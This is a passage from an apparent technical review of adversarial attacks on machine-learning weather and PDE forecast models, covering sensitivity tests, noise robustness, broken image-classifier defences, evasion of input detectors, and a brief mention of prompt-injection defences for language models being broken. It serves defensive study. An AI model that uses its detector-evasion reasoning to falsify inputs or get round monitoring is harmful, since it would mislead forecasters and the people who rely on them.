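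These results would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised typical weather maps. But the disturbances were broad or strong, and Hakim and Masanam judged the responses mostly by their general form. An attack uses weak changes coordinated over the whole globe, and a model could pass all four tests and still respond wrongly to many combinations of such changes.

Comparing derivatives covers far more directions at once. One backward run of a physical model's adjoint gives the sensitivity of one forecast quantity, such as a storm's strength, to every value in the starting state. Backpropagation does the same for a neural network. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, using 36-hour forecasts of Xynthia, a destructive European storm of 2010. The sensitivities had very similar structures, and perturbations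 based on them had similar effects. In both models, the storm's growth depended mainly on the same narrow band of moisture.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got a less favourable result for GraphCast. They changed the wind at one point in the jet stream and compared GraphCast's response six hours later with that of a physics-based model, MPAS-A. In both models a disturbance moved downstream, but in GraphCast a strong disturbance also remained at the original point, where MPAS-A had none. When they traced sensitivities backward in time, GraphCast was about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A and lacked the upstream sensitivity to temperature. NeuralGCM, which is partly physics-based, behaved more like MPAS-A but had noise at several heights.

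The disturbance may stay in place because GraphCast predicts the change from the current state and adds it to that state, so anything the network ignores is copied into the forecast. A wind error at a single grid point resembles nothing in the training data, and the network may never have learned to remove it. The humidity result is harder to interpret because the derivatives of MPAS-A leave out clouds, convection and radiation, which GraphCast's include, and a model with convection should be more sensitive to moisture.

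Attacks on tropical cyclone forecasts also suggest unphysical responses. Froelich and Engelke (2026) found in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* that standard attacks on GraphCast can control a cyclone's forecast path. But the resulting storms lacked realistic contrasts in temperature, pressure and wind, and were even blurrier than the model's usual ones.

#### Differences that occur naturally

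GraphCast does much better when the changes resemble real analysis errors. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a data assimilation system that ran for a month on real observations. The system used 20 slightly different forecasts to estimate the covariances of the background errors. GraphCast made these forecasts in one version, and the physics-based MPAS made them in the other. MPAS produced the main forecast in both, so only the treatment of small differences varied.

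The version with GraphCast was as good as the one with MPAS at most heights and often slightly better. It was worse near the top of GraphCast's grid, where the two models' levels don't match. Toedtli and colleagues also looked at how a single temperature measurement over the North Pacific would change the wind. Both versions produced a clockwise circulation at and above the measurement, as the balance between wind and temperature requires, but only the MPAS version produced the weak opposite circulation below it.

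The two studies of GraphCast don't necessarily conflict. Tian and colleagues changed one value and left its neighbours alone, which almost never happens in nature, while the 20 forecasts differed in smooth and mostly balanced ways. GraphCast may have learned from ordinary weather how to respond correctly to the second kind of change but not the first. If so, an attack budget that limits each value separately lets the attacker search directions that the training data didn't constrain, whereas a budget weighted by the covariance of analysis errors mostly rules those directions out.

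#### Comparisons with an exact reference

For weather, any disagreement could come from errors in the physics-based model. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided this problem by using a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four networks of different designs on a solver's output and compared the networks' gradients with those from the same solver's adjoint. The forecast quantity was the mean temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

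All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Their gradients differed much more. The cosine similarity in the table is 1 if the network's gradient points in the same direction as the true gradient and 0 if the two are unrelated. The relative error also counts errors in the gradient's size, and a gradient of zero would score 1.

| Network, from best to worst forecasts | Cosine similarity | Relative error of the gradient | Response in the network divided by response in the fluid |
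|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.3 | 2 | 7 |
| AFNO | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| FNO | 0.3 | 2 | 7 |

The last column is a rough estimate derived from the other two. It assumes an attacker makes a small change in the direction that affects the network most. If $g_F$ and $g_G$ are the gradients of the network and the solver and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the network's forecast changes by $\|g_F\|$ per unit of perturbation, while the real fluid changes by $\|g_G\|\cos\theta$. For the Swin Transformer, the forecast would change about seven times as much as the real fluid. For IFactFormer-RB, the two changes would be about equal.

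The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its gradients were no better than those of the worst. The differences between the networks persisted when Chen and colleagues also applied finite perturbations to the solver and the networks. All four networks learned from the same data, so the wrong responses must depend on the design of the network as well as the data. This fits the view that some adversarial examples are flaws of a particular network better than the view that they are all features of the data.

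Forecast accuracy can even be misleading about where a single network has learned the right response. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the Lorenz system of 1963, three equations that became the standard example of chaos. The system's solution circles one of two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other through an unstable region. The network explained 99.99% of the variance a short time ahead, and its derivatives can be compared with the exact ones from the equations.

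The network's derivatives were most accurate in the unstable region, where its forecasts were worst, and least accurate in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best. Small differences hardly grow in a stable lobe, so a network can have the wrong derivatives there and still forecast accurately. In the unstable region, a wrong response to a small difference soon produces a large error, so training corrects the response.

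## Models that respond too little to their input

In many of the errors described so far, the network responded too strongly to a change in its input. A network can also ignore a change that alters the correct answer. Standard attacks miss this failure because they search for small input changes that change the output a lot.

### Classifiers that ignore what matters

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this failure in image classifiers. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image altered so that a person would label it differently but the classifier's output stays the same. To make such images, they built a classifier that discards no information before its last step and can therefore be run backwards to produce an image. For ImageNet photographs, the classifier uses 1,000 of its final numbers to determine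 the class and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 class numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. They had similar success against an ordinary network using a gradient search.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this failure largely to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant information in the picture. If stripes are enough to identify every zebra in the training set, the network can minimize the loss without learning the animal's shape.

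Adversarial training can make the problem worse. It trains the network to give the original label for every perturbation within the budget, so if the budget is large enough to change what the picture shows, the network learns a wrong answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tested a classifier mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change within this budget. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within the budget, and for 88% of these at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50 digits, and for many of the edited digits the proof, though correct, guaranteed the wrong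 answer.

Networks trained with smaller budgets also did worse on such digits than networks with no defence. The problem didn't show in their accuracy on ordinary digits, because a tidy dataset contains what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels doesn't make a digit an 8, but in this dataset it is a fairly good clue to one and survives large perturbations.

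For a classifier, a perturbation budget is safe if it is below the smallest change that alters the correct label. A correct forecast changes as soon as the input does, so a budget can be safe only if some error is tolerated, and the safe budget shrinks as the forecast gets longer.

A network can be too sensitive to some changes in its input and too insensitive to others. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still almost perfect on random test points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly assigns it to the inner sphere.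 Ordinary attacks find this error but miss a second one, in which the attacker pushes a point from the inner sphere to the outer one through the ignored coordinates and the classifier's output doesn't change.

In forecasting, the second error corresponds to an input change $d$ for which $J_G d$ is large and $J_F d$ is close to zero, so the network's output barely changes when the solver's output changes a lot. An attack with a moving reference can find both kinds of error because it maximises the difference between the two outputs, regardless of which one changes.

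### Six learned models and a very small disturbance

The best evidence that weather models respond too little to their input comes from Selz and Craig. They took five slightly different analyses for 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and shrank the differences to 0.1% of their normal size. They used these states to start forecasts with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM, Microsoft's Aurora and the second version of Nvidia's FourCastNet. GenCast used the same random noise for all five forecasts, so only the starting states differed. They also ran the physics-based ICON model for comparison, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 km. They measured how much the wind at 300 hPa, about 9 km up, differed among the five forecasts.

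In the finest version of ICON, the variance of the wind grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. At the ordinary rate of one doubling a day, it would have grown by 41%. A model with only ordinary growth would therefore underestimate the wind differences at twelve hours by a factor of roughly 270.

Fast growth can also have the wrong cause, so Selz and Craig checked the learned models for six features of the butterfly effect in physics-based simulations. The models fell into two groups, and two models switched groups when they ran on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of the graphics processor (GPU) their designers intended.

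| Feature | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Ordinary, or a slight decrease | Faster than ordinary, by varying amounts |
| Differences grow where it rains | Yes | No | No |
| Correlation with the usual pattern of forecast uncertainty | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies widely |
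| Size of the patterns that differ most after 12 hours | Shifts to small scales | Shifts to large scales | Some shift to small scales |
| Share of growth due to winds that spread apart or converge | Over 50% | 30–40% | Varies, but below 50% |
| Limit to forecast range as the initial error shrinks | 12–13 days | None | About 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear for the others |

The low correlation for ICON is expected, because tiny differences first grow in thunderstorms, whereas today's much larger analysis errors grow mainly along the large-scale flow. In the first group of learned models, differences of every size grew in the large-scale pattern.

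Blurring alone does not explain the missing growth, because ICON at 80 km is about as smooth as most of the learned models and still showed all six features, at least qualitatively. After about 48 hours, the differences grew at similar rates in every model, so the learned models do reproduce the slower growth that matters most in everyday forecasting.

The detailed comparison covers only one starting date and uses another model as its reference, because nobody can observe two atmospheres that differ by a thousandth of the analysis error. But earlier simulations with other physics-based models also produced the fast growth.

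### Growth that comes from the processor

The second group's fast growth was mostly numerical noise. On a CPU, the growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's differences shrank to about a fifth of their size on a GPU. Pangu-Weather behaved the same on both processors, while Aurora and GenCast ran only on GPUs. Selz and Craig suspect that the noise arises because the models use lower numerical precision on GPUs, so rounding errors can exceed the tiny perturbations, and because GPUs can give slightly different results each time they run the same calculation.

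The noise was spread fairly evenly over the globe instead of being concentrated where it was raining. At small scales, it stopped growing at a level at least ten times too low. Real differences would keep growing until the forecasts were no more alike than two unrelated weather maps. GraphCast's 15-day limit looks realistic, but it arises because part of the noise happened to match large-scale patterns that do grow, and that part eventually disturbed the whole forecast.

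Anyone who attacks a forecast model with very small perturbations can mistake numerical noise for a response to the attack. Repeating the unperturbed forecast reveals only the noise that varies from run to run. A rounding error can be identical each time the model runs on the same input but change when the input changes, so comparing the results with a higher-precision CPU run is safer.

### What a tiny budget tests

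In ICON, the growth rate hardly depends on the size of the initial differences as long as they exceed about 10% of today's analysis uncertainty. Below that, smaller differences grow faster. In the first group of learned models, differences as small as 0.1% of that uncertainty still grow at the ordinary rate. When the initial differences are below about 10%, a small change in a learned forecast may therefore mean that the model responds too little, and a test that scores small changes as better would rank Pangu-Weather above ICON.

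The attack on GenCast probably had a budget of 7% of the typical background error, which falls in this range, yet it changed forecast winds by 30 m/s. The threshold may be lower than 10% for attacks, because the 10% figure comes from shrinking natural errors. An attack coordinates its changes over the whole globe, so even when each value changes very little, it can contain far more of a fast-growing large-scale pattern than a natural error of the same size.

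A moving reference is also harder to use at these budgets. ICON at 2.5 km and ICON at 20 km show early differences in the same broad regions, but the individual peaks are in different places. A point-by-point comparison would penalise one version of ICON for differing from the other. It makes more sense to compare how large the differences become and whether they grow in the right regions.

### Is the missing growth a defect?

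Selz and Craig trace the missing growth to the training data. The analyses used for training contain errors about a thousand times larger than the test perturbations, so they can't show how such small differences develop. A network trained on squared error also averages over all the true states that an analysis could represent. Two nearly identical analyses represent nearly the same set of states, so a perfectly trained network should produce nearly the same forecast from both.

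Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the problem to the data but doubt that averaging is the main cause. They trained networks on a system devised by Edward Lorenz in which 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, interact with 256 fast ones. All the networks had the same design and squared-error loss. Those trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but did not reproduce the fast error growth. Those trained on all the variables at the solver's time step did reproduce it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

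Squared-error training alone therefore doesn't remove the fast growth. Leaving small and fast processes out of the training data removes it and also improves the forecast, because the network learns the average effect of those processes without the errors they would introduce. The experiment doesn't rule out Selz and Craig's explanation for real weather, since its training data contained no analysis errors.

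Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Huawei trained four separate networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously and found that tiny differences grew slowly with the 24-hour network, whose forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and very fast with the 1-hour network, whose forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz system provides. The 1-hour network needs 24 times as many passes as the 24-hour network to cover a day, so accumulated errors could explain much of the lost skill. The fast growth also didn't always begin where it was raining, and it eventually produced more fine detail than ERA5 contains. The researchers don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

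Vonich and Hakim suggest that physics-based models, rather than learned ones, may misrepresent how small errors affect large-scale weather. GraphCast can forecast with skill for about a month from certain starting states, which should not be possible if tiny errors quickly ruined large-scale forecasts. They conclude that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales, in which case weak growth of small-scale errors in a learned model is "not necessarily a deficiency".

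This argument depends on the month-long forecasts, and Vonich and Hakim have since become less certain that those forecasts reveal anything about the atmosphere. Their search shows that GraphCast can produce a forecast that stays close to the real weather, but the real atmosphere could still be far more sensitive than GraphCast to a small disturbance.

Whether tiny errors should grow fast matters less for everyday forecasts than for tests of faithfulness. Analysis errors are so large today that the fast growth of tiny ones makes little difference, and Selz and Craig see no sign that its absence harms operational forecasts. They say rare situations may be an exception, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent, in which small-scale errors may spread unusually far. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the missing growth useful for predicting large-scale weather days ahead but a fault in a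 model meant to represent the physics. Anyone who tests faithfulness with tiny perturbations has to decide whether the solver's error growth is realistic, because if Vonich and Hakim are right, the solver is the wrong reference.

### Why random noise fades and chosen patterns grow

A model can damp random noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attack. Suppose the input has a million independent directions, and each forecast step multiplies differences by 10 along one of them and by 0.1 along all the others. A random perturbation of length 1 has only about 0.001 of that length in the growing direction. Its total length falls to about 0.1 after one step. It is still about 0.1 after two steps, when most of it lies in the growing direction, and it returns to about 1 after three. A perturbation of length 1 that starts in the growing direction reaches 1,000 after three steps.

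Vonich and Hakim added random noise to GraphCast's input geopotential field, at about a quarter of the typical analysis error. The difference between the forecasts with and without the noise first shrank and then, from day three, doubled about once a day. In a test that stopped after two days, GraphCast would have looked very stable.

Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, found without using gradients which perturbations grow in the 24-hour Pangu-Weather network. They add random noise to the starting state, run the forecast and extract the perturbation that the noise has turned into. They remove any overlap with earlier perturbations and use the result as the next one. After several rounds, they calculate which combination of the perturbations grows most. The resulting patterns were broad, followed the day's flow and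 grew from the start of the forecast. Random noise may take days to organise into such patterns, unless it falls where the air is ready to form thunderstorms. Winkler and Denhard add that Pangu-Weather compresses the weather into a much smaller internal representation, which removes noise.

Some of this damping is physically correct, because the real atmosphere also disperses unbalanced wind and pressure changes. But this effect can't explain Selz and Craig's result, because they used scaled-down realistic analysis errors instead of random noise.

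Because of damping, any method that relies on the forecast error also misses part of the input. When Vonich and Hakim searched for better starting states, they found that GraphCast can remove fine ripples in its first step. The ripples then hardly affect the loss, so the search doesn't remove them from the starting state, and the researchers had to add a separate penalty on them. This differs from gradient masking because the network really doesn't respond to the ripples, so the gradient is correctly close to zero.

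### Is FourCastNet robust?

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues tested how the second version of FourCastNet handles noise. They started from the ERA5 state of 13 September 2018, the day before Florence struck North Carolina, and added independent random noise to every grid value of all 73 variables. The noise ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation. They made 30 forecasts, each 84 hours long, at each noise level.

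With up to 10% noise, the predicted track stayed close to the real one. At 20% and above, it drifted away, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The predicted storm was too weak at every noise level, including zero. With heavy noise, the errors in the pressure field shrank during the forecast, as the network replaced the noise with more typical values.

They also replaced the whole input with random numbers. Within 84 hours, the network turned them into smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure and most other variables, but surface pressure stayed noisy, and relative humidity at 100 hPa kept impossible negative values from the input.

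Lizerbram and colleagues conclude that the model is robust, meaning that it handles imperfect inputs gracefully and gives stable predictions. This conclusion is fair for random measurement noise. If near-surface temperature varies by about 21 K, as in the *FABLE* data, 50% noise is about 10 K at each point, but it is independent from point to point, so averaging over a ten-by-ten block of points reduces it to about 1 K. Real weather never looks like this noise, and a forecaster given such a map would also assume that the smooth pattern underneath was the true one.

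Calling a model "robust" is misleading if it has only been shown to be stable under independent noise that averages zero. A network that always predicted average September weather would pass the stability test but miss the hurricane. Testing with independent noise is also a poor guide to how a model would respond to an attacker, who would choose a coordinated pattern. Noise with a nonzero average made the forecasts diverge completely within a few steps, but these shifts were large. Even the smallest, 2% of each variable's mean, changed sea-level pressure by about 20 hPa everywhere.

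A random input has no correct forecast, so an error message would be more useful than a plausible map. "Noise-tolerant" would describe the results better, because it wouldn't imply that the network responds correctly to real differences in the input.

Other models vary widely in how they handle noise. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added noise as large as each variable's standard deviation to the models' input. Aurora and a model of the same type as FourCastNetv2 turned the noisy input into realistic weather, and Aurora did so even when it started from a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather removed much of the noise but drifted into unrealistic states, while GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS gave badly disturbed forecasts.

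In another test, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June. Within days, both models' forecasts had shifted to typical June weather. A real winter atmosphere would take weeks to warm up under a June sun, so the models gave too much weight to the date and too little to the state of the air. The date resembles the bright pixels in the digit 8 because it reliably indicates the season in the training data and noise in the weather fields doesn't affect it.

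Changes to a real weather system are more informative than noise because a physics-based model can show what should follow. In *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, Zhu and An (2026) made tropical cyclones in Pangu-Weather slightly stronger or weaker by changing their central pressure by 1 to 3 hPa. In the Atlantic, the forecasts barely spread apart, much less than forecasts from physics-based models typically would. The same changes produced a realistic spread in the northwestern Pacific, and larger changes had a strong effect in both regions.

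## Why published defences failed, and how to test defences of forecast models

A forecast model that copes with random noise may fail under a coordinated attack, and a defence that stops one attack may fail against another designed to get round it. From 2017 on, researchers published many defences for image classifiers that did well in tests. Other researchers then broke them, usually because the original tests had used attacks that weren't designed to get round the defence.

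### The record in image classification

Many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed by 2017, so researchers began trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its training method but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. The fully informed attacker could beat all ten.

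Some of the detectors were networks trained to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked that. The attack succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

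Another detector ran the classifier many times, each time with random parts switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in the first informed attack. The measure of disagreement varied over several orders of magnitude, which made gradient search unreliable. Carlini and Wagner changed the loss to an average over many fixed versions of the network, and 98% of attacks then succeeded, so anyone who had stopped after the first informed attack would have greatly overestimated the detector. It was still the best of the ten, because on small colour photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them.

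In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven used CIFAR-10, and their accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences used adversarial training. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly, and its designers had run every check for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

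Almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen more defences, most of which had been tested with adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all defences, but they didn't choose them for being easy to break.

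The designers of these defences often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others chose a loss that measured the attack's success poorly, so even finding its maximum might not have produced a wrong label. Several combined their idea with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone. The attacks that finally worked all used well-known tools and were simpler than the ones that had failed.

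Also in 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and includes one that doesn't use gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and got a lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A standard attack like this exposes careless tests, but it can't replace an adaptive attack, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

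The same thing has since happened with language models. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" (2025), Rando and colleagues argued that these problems are harder than the earlier image problems, partly because it is often unclear what counts as a successful attack. Forecast models have this difficulty too.

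### Active learning and denoising

Few defences exist for models of physical systems, and most are recent. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) defends a neural operator that predicts the solution of Burgers' equation from the initial velocity at 64 points. The defence combines active learning with denoising. In active learning, an attack finds inputs on which the current network does badly, a solver computes the correct outputs for similar inputs, and the network trains on these. Between 30% and 70% of each new batch is reserved for ordinary inputs, to protect accuracy on them. For denoising, a small network in front of the operator compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers, expands them again, and blends the result with the original input.

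Each version of the defence could use 600 solver runs. The table gives the relative errors, with the error under attack measured against a moving reference.

| Training | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Ordinary and randomly perturbed inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising, ordinary inputs only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
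| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The moving reference is a good choice, but the attack is weak. It adds one smooth bump of fixed width to the initial velocity, so only the bump's position and height can vary. The search runs on the defended network, which makes the test adaptive in a narrow sense, but active learning has already trained the network on bumps of this kind. A gradient attack that could change all 64 values might find patterns that were not in the training data. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same type of attack for training and testing, and that each result comes from a single run.

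The last row of the table is also suspect, because it lists a worst error under attack of 0.83%, below the ordinary error of 1.21%. The attacker may choose a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so the true worst error can't be lower than the ordinary error on the same inputs. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search missed the worst case.

It is also unclear why denoising helps. Roy and colleagues say that the compression filters out high-frequency adversarial noise, but a bump this broad consists mostly of the same long waves as the ordinary inputs, so a filter for fine noise would let it through. Removing the bump would also add to the error, because the error is measured against the solver's output for the input with the bump. The improvement probably has another cause, such as the extra layers or a better fit to smooth inputs.

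Removing a perturbation makes sense when it comes from a false sensor reading and the real system hasn't changed. But experience with images suggests that an informed attacker can take the filter into account. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurred each picture by averaging every three-by-three block of pixels. It corrected 80% of the weakest adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. They then treated the blur as another layer of the network and attacked the combined network, which took no larger changes than attacking it without the defence. The denoiser for Burgers' equation is also differentiable, so anyone with the weights could attack it in the same way.

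### Training for the right response

*StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural operator without solver outputs, by reducing the amount by which the network's output violates the governing equation. It adds an attack that searches for inputs with a large violation, and it penalises changes in the violation, rather than in the output itself, relative to the size of the perturbation. For a linear equation, it proves that if the penalty were small for every perturbation, the network's response would stay close to the physical one. This guarantee is weaker when the equation itself is very sensitive.

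Huang and colleagues compute the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian and compare it with the exact physical value instead of trying to make it small. For a wave equation close to resonance, the exact value is 0.528 and StablePDENet's is 0.514.

Huang and colleagues' tests under attack are less convincing. They design each perturbation against an undefended network, using a fixed reference, then give the same perturbed input to the defended networks and score all the networks against the recomputed solution. They acknowledge that this is a common test for all the networks and not a worst case for each. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the attacker doesn't know about the defence. For the heat equation, the undefended network's error rises from 1.2% to 54% at the smaller budget, while StablePDENet's rises only from 2.3% to 2.7%. This shows that StablePDENet doesn't share the undefended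 network's worst weakness, but it may have others.

The table shows how strongly the physics and the networks respond to the perturbation, measured as the size of each response divided by the size of the perturbation. The last column gives the size of the difference between StablePDENet's response and the physical one, on the same scale.

| Equation | Physics | Undefended network | StablePDENet | StablePDENet's mismatch |
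|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.113 | 9.64 | 0.302 | 0.319 |
| Poisson | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 0.0289 | 0.0264 |
| Burgers | 0.328 | 1.64 | 0.422 | 0.207 |
| Helmholtz | 0.0143 | 0.0140 | 0.0128 | 0.0018 |

StablePDENet's defence removes most of the undefended network's false response, which for the Poisson equation is over a thousand times too strong. But a network that didn't respond at all would have a mismatch equal to the size of the physical response, which is 0.113 for the heat equation and 0.0084 for Poisson. StablePDENet's mismatch is about three times that on both, so the defence prevents extreme overreaction but doesn't produce the right response. Comparing only the sizes of the responses would miss the undefended network's error on the Helmholtz equation, where its response is almost exactly the right size but has the wrong shape, making its mismatch about twice StablePDENet's.

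An adaptive test would take little compute for the Helmholtz problem, because the solution has an exact formula. The tester could attack each network separately, maximising the distance between its output and the exact solution for the perturbed input.

### Looking for false data

A forecasting centre could also try to detect falsified data before the model uses them. The simplest checks compare each value with its usual range. In the attacks on heat-exchanger models by Roy and colleagues, every successful attack that changed a single input passed such a check. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for the EU's Destination Earth initiative, recommends monitoring the overall distribution of the inputs and their physical plausibility as well. According to the paper, an attack may get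 past such monitoring, but the monitoring still restricts what the attacker can do.

Imgrund and colleagues tested a statistical detector against their attack on GenCast. They assumed ideal conditions for the detector, with natural errors in the analysis that are Gaussian and have a constant, exactly known variance. Adversarial noise adds to this variance, and a chi-square test checks whether the total exceeds the known value. For each target, they used the smallest perturbation that would produce a forecast of extreme weather. The test detected 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. It detected more than 95% of the wind and rain attacks made with two older methods, which need much more noise.

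A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Imgrund and colleagues don't give one alongside these figures, but their other results allow a rough estimate. If the errors of the five million input values are independent, the measured variance fluctuates by about 0.06% by chance. The wind attacks raise the noise by about 0.08% and so the variance by about 0.16%, which is 2.5 times the chance fluctuation. A test that catches only 3% of such attacks must therefore have a threshold so strict that it gives a false alarm about once in 200,000 analyses. The rain results imply a similar threshold.

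Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that false-alarm rate, the same ideal test would catch roughly half of the wind attacks. The low published figures therefore come partly from the choice of threshold.

A real test would do much worse than the ideal one. If the state contains only 50,000 independent errors, the chance fluctuation in the variance is 0.6%, four times the increase from the attack. The typical size of analysis errors also changes with the weather and with the available observations, and nobody knows it to within 0.16%.

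#### Total variance and direction

A test of total variance ignores the feature that makes the attack effective. Suppose the attacker changes each of $n$ values by a fraction $\epsilon$ of its typical error, always in the harmful direction. The total variance rises by a fraction $\epsilon^2$, and its chance fluctuation is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the attack shifts the test result by

$$\epsilon^2\sqrt{n/2}$$

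standard deviations. But along the harmful direction, the shift is the $\epsilon\sqrt n$ calculated earlier. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $n$ is five million, the shift is 0.16 in the first case and 22 in the second. The variance test would almost certainly miss an attack that is obvious to anyone who knows where to look. Tests that compare the distribution of values with the usual one have the same weakness, because they ignore how the changes at different places fit together.

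A directional test needs to know which direction to check. The defender has the model's weights and can compute the gradient $g$ of any forecast quantity, such as the wind over London in two days, with respect to the starting state. Let $d$ be the difference between the new analysis and the background, and let $C$ be the covariance of such differences on ordinary days. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g\cdot d}{\sqrt{g^{\top} C\, g}} .$$

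An attacker would have trouble evading this test, because $g\cdot\delta$ is, to first order, the change that the perturbation $\delta$ causes in the forecast. Making it small would also make the attack ineffective. The defender doesn't know the target in advance, but can check many targets without losing much sensitivity. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% requires raising the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations for one target to about 5.6 for a million.

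The difficult part is $C$. If correlated errors make natural differences along a broad pattern ten times larger, the shift of 22 shrinks to 2.2, below the threshold. The test would work best against attacks that use fine patterns rarely found in nature.

For longer forecasts, the gradient becomes unreliable, but the defender can run the model from both the background and the new analysis. Comparing the two forecasts shows whether the latest observations changed the forecast more than new observations usually do. An attack that adds 30 m/s to the wind over a city from one run to the next should stand out.

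Genuine observations can also change a forecast sharply, especially before a severe storm, so an alarm should prompt a closer look rather than rejection of the data. The centre could, for example, repeat the analysis, leaving out one satellite at a time, and see whether the change disappears. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a patient attacker might spread smaller perturbations over a longer period. Each new background would then contain some of the earlier falsification, and no single change would look unusual.

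Attacks may also leave traces inside the model. Ueyama and colleagues tracked GenCast's internal values as it removed noise in 20 stages. Under the direct attack, these values moved sharply away from those for the real weather after about stage 14. A detector might use this, but the comparison relied on the true later state, which a forecaster under attack wouldn't have. The attack also wasn't designed to hide the trace. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested checked whether a classifier's internal values looked typical. On colour photographs, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals.

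### Certified bounds and ensembles

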